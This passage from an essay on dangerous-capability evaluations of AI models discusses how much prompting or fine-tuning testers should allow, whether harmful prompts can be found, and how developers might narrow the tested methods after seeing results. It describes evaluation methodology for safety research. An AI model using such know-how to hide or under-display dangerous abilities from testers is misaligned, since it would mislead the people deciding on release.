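The purpose also determines what the limit should count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A clinic without programmers would have to include that work, because a short prompt is no use to people who can't find it. If the weights are published, one expert could search for months and post the result online, and everyone else would only have to copy a short file.

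Considering who might use a prompt also helps in judging Petrov's worry about safety. He writes that if a transformer can produce any behaviour with the right prompt, it may be impossible to prevent harmful behaviour. He adds that this may not apply to real models, because his proof needs special weights. For a company that offers a model online, whether a harmful prompt exists matters less than whether someone could find it and fit it in the context, so a prefix too long for any computer to store is not a danger.

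Choosing the help by purpose doesn't completely remove the triviality problem. An attacker with enough money could train a dangerous model from scratch, so every set of weights would count as dangerous relative to that budget. The company therefore needs the comparison in the last column of the table. If the same attacker would do just as well with a model that is already public, publishing the new weights adds little danger, even if the attacker could make them very harmful.

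### What a purpose-set limit tells us about the model

An ability defined in this way is a fact about the checkpoint as well as about the person making the decision. The company's purpose determines how much fine-tuning to allow and what score would be dangerous, but once the company has settled both, its purpose doesn't affect whether the checkpoint can reach that score. Similarly, a fire door may have to resist flames for 30 minutes because the people in a building need that long to leave, but whether it lasts 30 minutes depends on the door.

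A fire door that passes a 30-minute test might last 31 minutes or 90, and a yes-or-no verdict on a model leaves out the same kind of information. If a company tests its model only with prompts and later wants to publish the weights, the old verdict is no longer enough even though the weights haven't changed, because other people could then fine-tune them. If the testers had recorded the model's best score at each of several levels of help, including fine-tuning, the company could use the same results for both decisions and set a separate line between acceptable and dangerous for each.

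Engineers can test a door by heating it in a furnace for 30 minutes, but testers can't try all the permitted help on a model, so a failure to bring out a dangerous ability partly reflects how well they searched. A developer who wants to publish could also choose a narrow class of help after seeing which methods succeed. Stating the class and the amount of searching before the test would make that harder.

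A test's purpose is least useful as a guide to permitted help when the test is meant to find out what training put into the weights. For the chemistry question in the table, the permitted help must contain no chemistry. This clearly excludes a list of reactions and allows a note about the answer format. But advice to check that the same number of atoms appears on both sides of an equation might remind one model of a rule it knows and teach the rule to another. The tester can't decide whether to permit that advice without already knowing what the model has learned.
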